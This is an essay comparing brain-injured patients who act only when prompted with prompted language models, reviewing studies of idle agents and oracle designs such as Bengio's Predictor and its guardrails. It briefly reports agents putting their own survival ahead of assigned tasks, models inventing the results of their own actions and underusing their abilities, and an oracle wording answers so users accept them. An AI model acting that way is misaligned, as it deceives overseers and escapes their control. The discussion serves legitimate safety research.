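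Habib acknowledges that prompts sometimes fail, which is easier to explain with a weak signal than with his gear analogy. If the circuits for movement and thought are intact and a prompt drives them directly, an order should nearly always work. He could say that patients who don't respond have damage beyond the emotional circuit, and in some cases they probably do.

The two accounts may not be rivals. Levy and Dubois describe a failure to link emotion with behaviour as a separate form of apathy from the inability to start. Yet they attribute the inability to start to damage in two territories of the pallidum, one of which handles emotion. A patient with damage to both territories could have a weak signal and a broken link between emotion and action. The grip experiment shows the broken link but does not test whether signals in general are too weak.

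Levy and Dubois thought that a loss of focus in the signals to the frontal cortex could also explain apathy in Parkinson's disease, so studies of that disease might have helped to settle the matter. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues, 2017) reviews them. The evidence was good for a link between apathy and poor thinking, inconsistent for emotion, and lacking for a failure of self-activation. So the weak-signal account still depends mostly on evidence from people with direct damage to the basal ganglia.

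More recently, *Aberrations in Voluntary Thought Initiation* (Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared the empty mind to freezing, the sudden inability to step forward that affects many people with Parkinson's disease. The paper, a short review without new data, argues that when the caudate is underactive, the inner part of the pallidum inhibits the thalamus too strongly, and thoughts cannot start. This explanation fits patients with caudate damage, but it is harder to apply to patients whose pallidum is itself damaged, since that damage should weaken the inhibition.

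Two people can also need prompting for different reasons. Carers of apathetic people with Parkinson's disease often complain that the person will do things when prompted but not of their own volition, which sounds just like auto-activation deficit. Yet *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports almost the reverse of the grip result. The apathetic patients' pupils widened less than usual for a reward, but they still moved their eyes faster for it when a target appeared. Their trouble may be that rewards don't seem worth much to them in the first place. The researchers also suggest that a difference in eye speed would have been easy to miss, because eye speed changed by only 3.9 per cent between no reward and 50 pence, while the pupil measure changed by up to 59 per cent.

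### The man who waited for the green light

If lost sensitivity to reward causes at least some of the inertia, restoring it should help a patient to start things without a prompt. Doctors managed this in one case. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the inner part of the pallidum on both sides. He had been exuberant and outgoing, but after the strokes he lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He moved to a new flat and never set up his music system, although he had been an enthusiast. He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

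KD's intelligence was normal and he was not depressed. He seems to have been less severely affected than the professor or the police officer, and Adam and colleagues do not report that his mind was empty. But he never asked questions or brought up a topic of conversation, and he gave short answers to other people's questions.

In the main experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, and had to look at a target when it went green. He could earn up to £1.50, but the reward shrank quickly with each fraction of a second he delayed. If he looked before the green light, he paid a fine of 10 pence. People need about 200 milliseconds to launch an eye movement, so anyone who waits for the green light loses most of the money. The best plan is to start the eye movement during the amber light, guessing when the green will come.

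The green light is a prompt, and the game pays people to act without waiting for it. Healthy volunteers made 42 per cent of their eye movements early, including those that earned a fine. KD almost always waited for the prompt. He made 8 per cent of his early and, unlike the volunteers, did not get bolder with practice.

In a second experiment a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid money. Healthy people shifted their gaze slightly faster towards the paying side. KD's speed was within the normal range, but he was no faster towards the paying side.

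The researchers then gave him a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. An hour later he played the traffic-light game again. He moved early in 14 per cent of the first hundred trials and 43 per cent of the last hundred, and he now looked faster towards the rewarded side in the other experiment. He took levodopa for some months, stopped for four weeks, and then started ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on the cells' dopamine receptors.

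| | Early eye movements | Average winnings per trial | Faster towards the paying side by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 42% | 18p | 13 ms |
| KD before treatment | 8% | 14p | 1 ms |
| KD after months on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 36 ms |
| KD after four weeks without drugs | about as before treatment | 14p | no significant difference |
| KD on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 25 ms |

His daily life also improved, moderately on levodopa and markedly on ropinirole. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in events around him and found a job. His score on a measure of lost initiative and interest fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range.

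Practice cannot explain most of this, because the improvement faded when he stopped taking the drug. Six healthy people who played twice without a drug did not improve in the second session. In twelve others, a blind comparison with a placebo found that levodopa had no significant effect on winnings or speed. Adam and colleagues report no placebo test for KD, though, and his hopes for the treatment may have contributed. They also consider whether he had just been avoiding the 10 pence fine. That could explain his behaviour in the traffic-light game, but the other experiment had no fine and he ignored the money there too.

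The drug gave KD no topic, goal or standard for being finished, yet he looked for work once he was taking it. This suggests that he could still form goals and had lost whatever makes them lead to action. That fits Habib's gear analogy, with dopamine as the fuel, but it also fits the idea that dopamine strengthens a weak signal. Adam and colleagues measured only eye movements, so it remains unknown whether KD's body had responded to the rewards all along, as skin responses showed in the patients in the grip experiment.

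Levodopa may not help other patients. It did not improve LD's drive, even at 750 milligrams a day, more than twice KD's dose. KD's strokes had spared part of the pallidum, and a scan showed that his dopamine supply to the striatum was intact. LD had more extensive damage, including large lesions in the striatum, where much of the dopamine has to act.

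## How closely does a prompted language model match the patients?

KD, the man in the traffic-light game, occasionally moved before the green light. A chat model never replies before it is prompted, because of how the software produces replies.

When somebody sends a message, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the neural network. The network outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of "Elephants don't play", which ChatGPT continues with "chess". The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs.

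The reply ends when the network produces a special token that marks the end, or when the reply reaches the developer's length limit. The model is then idle again, and its network has not changed. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out that a language model keeps no record of an exchange unless somebody puts the text back into its input. Chat programs do this automatically by resending the earlier conversation with each new message. The professor differed from the model in this respect, because his memory was intact and he could recall his last visit without a transcript.

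A language model depends on an outside program even in the middle of a sentence. Each run of the network produces one token, and the program has to start the next run. A nurse who says "go on" when her patient slows down does something similar, though she doesn't have to do it after every word.

Prompting also works more reliably on models than on patients, some of whom don't respond. According to the philosophy manuscript *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026), a language model always produces an output when it receives an input, unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

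| What a prompt can supply | The patients | A bare chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to start | Usually need it, though some act without it at times | Always needs it |
| Topic | Those with empty minds seem to need it | Needs some text, but the text can be vague |
| Goal | The police officer needed it; the man with the lawn mower perhaps did not | Uncertain |
| Standard for being finished | Little evidence; most stop too early | Has learned when to end a reply |
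| Renewed push | Many need it during a task | Needs it after every token, and the program supplies it |

A prompted language model closely matches the patients in how it initiates action. A bare chat model depends on prompts more completely than any of the patients, since the professor got himself out of bed and another man counted unasked. When a chat app sends an unrequested message, the surrounding software has prompted the model. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an "autonomous" overnight session that began when a program detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes and sent the model a message to that effect.

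A match on initiation alone doesn't mean much, because a pocket calculator also does nothing until somebody presses a key. The comparison is interesting because a model, like the businessman at the card table, can do difficult and varied things once it has started. It is harder to tell whether a model lacks only the ability to start unprompted, or lacks goals as well.

### Models without a task

A researcher can leave a patient alone and observe what he does, but a chat model produces nothing to observe unless it is called. Studies of models "left alone" therefore keep calling the model without giving it a task, which is more like telling a patient "do whatever you like" every few minutes. These calls prompt the model to start without setting a definite topic or goal, so they are a reasonable way to look for goals that did not come from the prompt.

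In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six leading models of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle the model could store notes, read them back and send messages to a human operator, and its output from each cycle became part of the input to the next. He instructed each model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

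All 18 runs produced a good deal of text, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. In seven runs the model set up a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies, devised a variation on an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, wrote a simulation and found four bugs by reading through its code. In four runs the model experimented on itself. In one of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven runs the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

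The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, and Grok 4 produced each pattern once. With three runs per model, this consistency could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why all six GPT-5 and o3 runs matched.

This behaviour is unlike that of the professor sitting silently in the consulting room, but the set-up itself kept prompting the model. The instructions stated that there were "no external triggers", yet the program called the model again as soon as it finished each cycle. They also described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", which comes close to giving it a goal. When Gemini asked about its purpose in one run, the operator told it that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Szeider thinks that training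 on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the patterns.

A larger study found much less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models access to folders of records from four invented public services, such as a city's budget round and a hospital's ward planning. The folders contained unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. Each model had up to 50 turns in which it could read and write files, run code or declare itself finished. They collected 2,400 runs under four prompts. Three were open, such as "Do what you want.", and the fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files.

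Under the open prompts, the models read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs, though they read the records in only half of them. Four open runs in five were "idle", meaning that the model wrote no file and carried on until it ran out of turns or time. Over a quarter of all turns in the study were spent rereading files, and one small Mistral model repeated the same actions for 50 turns and ended by opening the file it had started with.

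A patient left alone usually stops, whereas these models kept going without getting anywhere. This difference comes from the set-up, in which the program kept calling the models. But both the patients and the models showed a large gap between what they did on their own and what they did when somebody named the task.

The gap between identifying work and doing it remained even when the prompt told the model to look for work. In 600 further runs, the instruction was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." For the nine models also tested in the main study, the output named at least one piece of outstanding work in 59 per cent of runs, but the model did some of that work in only 3.1 per cent. In this respect the models resemble the people with adynamia, who have plans but don't start on them.

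There are more innocent explanations for the inactivity. An assistant who finds a city's budget files might be right not to change them without instructions. In about a third of the open runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that it needed an instruction. The set-up gave it no way to ask for one, so Kozachek and Srivastava had to count these runs as inactive. They also note that their folders never changed, so models that respond well to events would look less active than they are.

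The models differed too much for an average to be very useful. Google's Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any open run, while the Swiss model Apertus 8B produced something in 90 per cent, although most of it was boilerplate. None of the ten was a leading model of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in the extra runs because the older model was no longer available, behaved quite unlike the other nine. It worked on an outstanding problem in 87 per cent of its runs, and in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

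Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. Szeider found it active in all three runs. Kozachek and Srivastava found that it produced something in only 32.2 per cent of its open runs with the records, and in 10.7 per cent when the folder was nearly empty. The studies gave the model different instructions and measured activity differently, since Szeider counted any writing as activity and had no category for doing nothing. How much initiative a model shows seems to depend a lot on how its situation is described to it.

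Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, saw this happen over a longer period. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, with a timer to wake them, internet access and a budget to live on. At first the agents mostly responded to messages. In late April the researchers removed a built-in instruction that began "You have no independent goals" and described the agents as artificial life instead. After that, the number of messages the agents sent without a recent message from anyone else rose steeply. The researchers were changing other things during the run and say they can't isolate the cause.

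The agents wrote essays, composed music and made a small game, but none earned enough to cover its costs before its starting budget ran out, and the researchers had to put them on an allowance of $15 a day. One agent did sell a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. The agents struggled to earn money partly because many sites demand a phone number or a test that only people are meant to pass. But Masumori and colleagues also conclude that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is "markedly weaker, left to itself" at finding the problems it must solve to keep going. LD showed a similar gap in card sorting.

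### Does a model try as hard as it can?

The patients in the grip-force experiment could squeeze hard on instruction but did not squeeze harder for more money. A rough equivalent for models is to set a goal and check whether they make full use of abilities that they have shown elsewhere. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test of this kind. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

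GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the model's abilities allow − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, however limited they are, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed several per block to tell reliably which were tallest. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 cm, the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16 cm. Its score is then 1/2.

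To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested the steps separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and step, with three, four and five blocks. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random distractions.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and on some tasks the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short at all.

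The parallel with the grip test is fairly good. In both experiments, the subject could do the task but did worse when it had to set its own level of effort. But the point of the grip test was to vary the reward, and Everitt and colleagues did not vary how much a tower was worth. A closer copy would offer different rewards for the same tower and count the measurements.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from a lack of drive. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measuring. People make similar trade-offs, and the study had no human group to show how many measurements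 an ordinary person would take.

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the models of 2026. Newer models complete longer tasks, but they won't necessarily score higher. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, yet did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it did not make full use of its ability. The researchers also tried some models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

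The nearest recent work is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses a different method, so its results can't show a trend. It varied the difficulty of an agent's tasks and searched the network's internal activity for information about the goal. The agent handled changes that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could affect its behaviour.

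### Thinking between prompts

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that language models lack something more basic than effort. When he wrote, they had been trained on more text than any person could read, and tens of millions of people had used them, yet none seemed to have produced a major breakthrough. He suggests this is because they don't learn from what they do and have no background thinking. A person's mind keeps working when it has no task, and this produces puns, worries, names it had forgotten and, very occasionally, a good idea. Neuroscientists associate this mind-wandering with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when a person isn't concentrating on anything.

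Gwern proposes a daydreaming loop to fill the gap. A program picks two facts at random from a store and prompts a model to find a connection between them. It then prompts a model to judge whether the result is interesting, and adds the good results to the store, where they can be combined with other facts. Almost all of the pairs would be useless. He guesses that the loop might multiply the cost of running a model by up to twenty, and doubts that many customers would pay for it.

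Gwern remarks that few people report ever having no background thoughts, except perhaps after psychedelics or meditation, but several patients in the dream study reported having none. If he is right about models, this blank mind is the closest human equivalent of a model between calls. But these cases can't show whether background thinking is necessary for new ideas. Some of the patients were bad at coming up with rules in the card-sorting test, as his argument would predict, but damage to a separate circuit for planning may explain that.

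The best reply to Gwern is that models have since found new things without any daydreaming. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* cites an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The disproof probably took many runs, so one could call it a compute-heavy search of the kind Gwern had in mind. But the conjecture was a known problem, so the disproof doesn't refute a narrower version of his claim, that a chat model doesn't come up with questions nobody has thought to ask it.

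Another reply is that background thinking is easy to add. Gwern agrees that the loop would not be hard to build. Masumori and colleagues gave their agents processes that run while the agent is at rest. These sort its memories, generate suggestions for what it could do next and give it a question to reflect on. The bare model still runs only when a program calls it, but the whole system stays active between conversations.

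### Does it have goals of its own?

Barandiaran and Almendros go further than Gwern. They hold that a language model by itself is not an autonomous agent, because it fails three conditions. It is not the product of its own activity, as a living body is, and its activity does not directly affect it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. And it is only partly the origin and lasting source of its dealings with the world. They instead call it an interlocutor, or "a library-that-talks", which can take part in a purposeful conversation without having a purpose itself.

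On this analysis, the patients and the models share only some deficits. A patient is a living body that maintains itself, even if somebody has to tell him to eat. He does badly on the third condition because other people start most of his interactions with them. The second condition is the one that matters for goal content, and the police officer may have come close to failing it.

The manuscript that cites the unit distance result makes a similar claim about models and extends it to agents that run in loops. On this view, people are inclined to act, while a model is "impelled" by whatever input it receives. But we can know that an input always triggers an output without knowing what the model will aim at once it has started. The son's order at the lawn mower also set his father going, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the father had no purposes.

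A better reply to Barandiaran and Almendros is that a model's behaviour has regularities that the prompt doesn't supply. In Szeider's study, the same instructions led GPT-5 to projects and Claude Opus 4.1 to philosophy every time. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task. These tendencies presumably come from training, so Barandiaran and Almendros could say they are not the model's own. But people also acquire many of their goals from parents, schools and advertising. A model that consistently steers towards something would be worth worrying about wherever the tendency came from.

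There is still little evidence for such steering. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with people in a task where the player chooses which goals to pursue. The models' choices differed from people's, so a model's free choices are a poor guide to a person's, but the task required players to choose something. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals that they had put in the prompt, and say that measuring goals acquired in training would also be valuable.

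It remains uncertain whether a model left without a task is more like the man at the lawn mower, who seems to have had a goal, or the police officer, who had none. Models named outstanding work and then left it undone, which suggests the man at the mower, but they also said they needed an instruction, which suggests the police officer. The wording of a model's instructions complicates both readings. The agents in the OpenLife project became more active at least partly because a few sentences in their instructions changed, so some of the goals a model shows may come from the description somebody has given it.

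## Are oracle designs a deliberate version of the condition?

Researchers who propose oracles want an AI system that answers questions well and does nothing else, which superficially resembles the professor in the consulting room. But they care more about whether the system has goals of its own than about whether it waits for a question, and it is unclear how much the patients can tell us about goals.

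Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea of an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could steer the future towards its own goals, which might be flawed. Solving this problem in general had proved considerably harder than researchers expected. An oracle seemed less dangerous because a system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do damage.

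This motive doesn't require an oracle to lack goals. It only requires that the oracle can't do much about them.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with three other forms that a powerful AI might take. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad goals in the world without waiting for orders. A tool is software that isn't an agent.

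The patients are closer to genies than to oracles, because they carry out orders as well as answer questions. The clearest example is the travelling salesman, who did one thing per prompt.

*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, points out that an oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent that can act only by answering. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. He dictated a bestselling memoir by blinking one eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. He could only respond to prompts, yet he had plans and carried them out. A superintelligent oracle that was an agent could presumably do much more with its answers.

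Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a related design in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could supply very advanced abilities through many separate services. Each would do a defined task with limited time and resources, and finish when it had delivered its result. One service might design a bridge and another check the design. Such a service can do more than answer questions, so its safety depends on the limits of its task.

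| Design | What starts it | What it can do | Where its goals come from | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that is a tool | A question | Answer | The question | The police officer |
| Oracle that is a confined agent | A question | Answer | Possibly its own | Bauby |
| Genie | A command | Act, then pause | The command | The salesman |
| Sovereign | Nothing, after its launch | Act | Broad standing goals | A healthy person |
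| Bounded service | A task | Act within set limits | The task | The man at the lawn mower, once his son had spoken |

The last column is only a rough guide, because bounded services would stop at a limit their designers set, whereas the patients usually stop before finishing the task.

### An AI without preferences

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, leads the best-known current work on a system of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

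Bengio and colleagues describe agency as having three pillars: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have very few affordances and no goal-directedness.

Initiation is not one of the three pillars. The paper's only neurological example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who in its terms has intelligence but no affordances. The professor still had both, since he could walk, talk and teach. He had lost initiation and probably some of his goals. A system could therefore wait for prompts as he did and still have all three pillars, in which case waiting would do little to make it safe.

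They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to continue text isn't, but they say that developers typically make it goal-directed by rewarding it for answers that people like. By this standard, a chat model is not the sort of oracle they want, even if people only ask it questions.

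The patients give mixed results on the same test. The police officer, who no longer seemed to have favourite dishes, came close to having no preferences. The patients in the grip experiment still had preferences, since some part of them registered that more money was better, even though this no longer affected their effort. KD's recovery on dopamine drugs suggests that goals can survive the injury and guide behaviour again.

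A system that copied the grip patients exactly would have preferences, but the link between those preferences and its actions would be broken. Its safety would depend on the link staying broken. Bengio and his co-workers instead want a system that has no preferences.

### How to train one

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they would try to build an oracle in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Most of them work at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. The system's question-answering part, the Predictor, is meant to approximate the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to a statement after weighing a fixed body of evidence.

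The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. An ordinary language model trained on a web page containing the sentence "I would do anything to stay alive" learns to produce sentences like it. The Predictor's data would instead record that a certain person wrote the sentence on a certain date, and the Predictor would learn to explain why someone might write it. The hope is that it learns about human drives without acquiring them. For the same reason, the Predictor would not start from an existing language model.

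The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training. Developers can train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they must never reward it for those effects. They also must not pick the best version by checking how its published forecasts turned out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a system with no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

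The Predictor also keeps no record of earlier questions, so, unlike the professor, it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, surrounds the Predictor and controls which answers are released. Before an answer goes out, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

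Most of this is still a proposal. The 2026 article states what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm for that step and leaves experiments to future work. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, from September 2026, reports that the C$300 million will pay for more researchers and for computing power, which LawZero says it needs to pursue the research at scale.

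The expected use has also shifted from answering people to supervising other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the Predictor in this role. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate what could go wrong. Both systems would also be subject to other checks and controls. The Predictor would still only answer questions, but they would come from software, perhaps thousands of times an hour.

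### Could a goal get in anyway?

Training might produce a Predictor with hidden aims even though nobody rewarded them. The central result of the 2026 article is an upper limit on the chance of this:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose the Predictors that random settings would produce before any training are grouped by how far they are from the ideal answers. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

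Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each mistake had a 1 in 100 chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

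Real mistakes are often not independent. A Predictor with one false belief, such as that encouraging a lonely person to drop his friends is harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes because of it. So R may be far larger than the illustration suggests. Nobody can currently calculate R or C directly, and the researchers acknowledge that tests could show that their estimate of R is wrong but could not prove it right.

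They want the system to explain its reasoning in plain language, so that people can look for signs of an agenda. They concede that a network might also hold beliefs that it never puts into words, much as the grip patients responded to money without making more effort to get it.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

Suppose all of this works and the oracle has no goals. Its answers can still cause harm, because people act on them.

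Imagine a sound bank with a 2 per cent chance of failing this month. Thousands of depositors read an oracle's public forecasts. If the forecast is 10 per cent or less, they leave their money in the bank. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing.

Only forecasts of 2 per cent and 99 per cent turn out to be accurate. If the forecast is 5 per cent, the real chance of failure is 2 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, the real chance is 99 per cent. A forecast *q* is self-consistent if *q* = *f*(*q*), where *f*(*q*) is the chance of failure once *q* is public. Both 2 per cent and 99 per cent meet this condition, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

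The problem gets worse if developers grade forecasts against outcomes. A common method scores a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the bank fails with the forecast probability *q*, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.0196 for the 2 per cent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 per cent forecast. The forecast that ruins the bank gets about half the penalty because its outcome is more predictable. This grading would favour versions of the oracle that start bank runs, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning banks.

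Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that incentive, because the grades never reach the Predictor. It still leaves two correct forecasts. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for the forecast in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or has no influence. That gives 2 per cent, which also comes true once it is public. In the 2026 version, the scaffold chooses among self-consistent forecasts by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one. That also gives 2 per cent.

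Now suppose the bank is shakier and has a 12 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The imagined-world method gives 12 per cent, which is above the depositors' threshold, so publishing it sets off the run. The only forecast that comes true after publication is 99 per cent, so the oracle no longer has a forecast that is both accurate and harmless.

At this point the guardrail should withhold the forecast. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of harm. Publishing the forecast raises the chance of harm from 12 per cent to 99 per cent, which raises the log-odds from about −2.0 to about 4.6, an increase of 6.6. If the designers allow an increase of less than 1, the guardrail withholds the forecast. For the sound bank, publishing a forecast of 2 per cent doesn't change the log-odds, so the scaffold can release it.

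However, depositors who learn that the system withholds only dangerous forecasts may treat a missing forecast as a warning, as they might if a central banker refused to comment on one particular bank. The 2026 paper states that its method assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that situations in which silence is risky need separate analysis. The scaffold could withhold some harmless forecasts at random to make a missing forecast a weaker warning sign, but the oracle would then be less useful.

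### Questions that call for a plan

Some questions ask how to achieve something. Suppose a mayor asks how to halve the city's recorded burglaries within a year. A good answer requires searching through many possible plans, and a thorough search may find that the cheapest is to make burglaries harder to report. That plan answers the question, but it isn't what the mayor wanted.

According to *superintelligence 16 tool ais*, another discussion from the same reading group, Bostrom seems to hold that a strong enough search is more or less a goal, so a powerful tool would have the same problems as an agent. One participant replies that tools seem safer because they are more transparent. He can pause an ordinary program that searches for solutions, and he is fairly sure that no agent will emerge from it.

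I think both points hold, and which one applies depends on what the search covers. If it covers only plans for the city, it can turn up bad plans, but the mayor can reject them. If it also covers what the oracle itself might do, such as wording its answer so that the mayor accepts it, the oracle becomes dangerous in the way an agent is. The businessman at the card table searched for good plays without taking charge of the rest of his day, but he had few options to search.

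In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that requests for plans could bring back the risks they want to avoid, even without any reward. A system that picks the plans most likely to succeed may behave much like one that maximises a reward, and it may find loopholes in its safety rules. Their main response is to use the guardrail to check each plan for likely harm. In the 2026 design, the Predictor only estimates probabilities, and any search for plans happens in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. But the mathematical result covers only the Predictor, not scaffolds that act as agents.

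### Who is asking?

An honest oracle would also be useful to someone who wants to do harm. The 2025 paper mentions designing biological weapons and tailoring propaganda to sway an election. A user could keep asking for the next step towards a goal and act on each answer, which would make the oracle part of an agent.

The designers again reply with the guardrail, along with security measures and law, and say that technical measures alone won't be enough. The 2026 result doesn't cover misuse.

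The Predictor's lack of memory prevents it from pursuing a long plan, but it also makes misuse harder to catch. A chemist planning a poisoning could ask twenty questions, each innocent on its own. The guardrail would need a history of earlier questions to detect the pattern, and the scaffold can supply one. A determined person might still spread the questions over several accounts.

### Why the patients seem harmless

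The harmlessness of the professor and the businessman is weak evidence that oracles would be safe, because it has explanations that would not apply to a powerful oracle.

The professor's answers were brief and contained nothing another well-read man couldn't have said. One neurologist heard them, and he was not waiting to act on them. The businessman's advice on a hand of bridge could at worst lose his partner the game. Many of the patients also plan badly, so they are unlikely to have produced an elaborate plan like the one that makes the mayor's question risky.

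The people around these patients could usually check what they said. When the 78-year-old woman made false claims about her family, her doctors could find out the truth. Someone who asks a superhuman system about a new drug may be unable to check the answer, and thousands of other people may get the same answer on the same day.

The bank example would work just as well with a patient in an influential job. If the governor of a central bank had auto-activation deficit, he might sit silently in his office all morning, then truthfully tell a reporter who phoned that a certain bank had a 12 per cent chance of failing. Depositors would still rush to withdraw their money, even though he had started nothing and wanted nothing.

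## Does the comparison show that capable systems need not become self-directed agents?

People have drawn lessons about AI from these patients since at least March 2005. Rafal Smigrodzki had been arguing on extropy-chat, a mailing list about the future of technology, that an AI built only to know things was unlikely to turn against its owners. He compared it to a cortex without much else attached. He reasoned that the human brain has complex circuitry devoted to motivation, so a machine without it would probably have no motive to rebel.

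A week later he came across Habib's work on athymhormia, which seemed to show the same thing in people. The patients had damaged circuitry and little will, but they showed essentially normal intelligence when somebody prompted them verbally. In *The athymhormic AI*, Smigrodzki (2005) predicted that the first useful general AI would be "athymhormic, at least mildly so, rather than Friendly".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, his term for one with reliably benevolent goals. If Smigrodzki was right, the first general AI systems would not need good goals because they would hardly have goals at all. Smigrodzki asked Yudkowsky what he thought, and Yudkowsky replied.

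In that reply, also titled *The athymhormic AI*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that values determine what a mind thinks about, that the patients might be relying on habit, that brain-damaged people are a poor guide to AI, and that an AI of this kind would lose out to its rivals.

### Choosing what to think about

A mind can't think about everything, so it has to choose which questions are worth its time. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to build an efficient estimator of real-world probabilities without a system of values to guide these choices.

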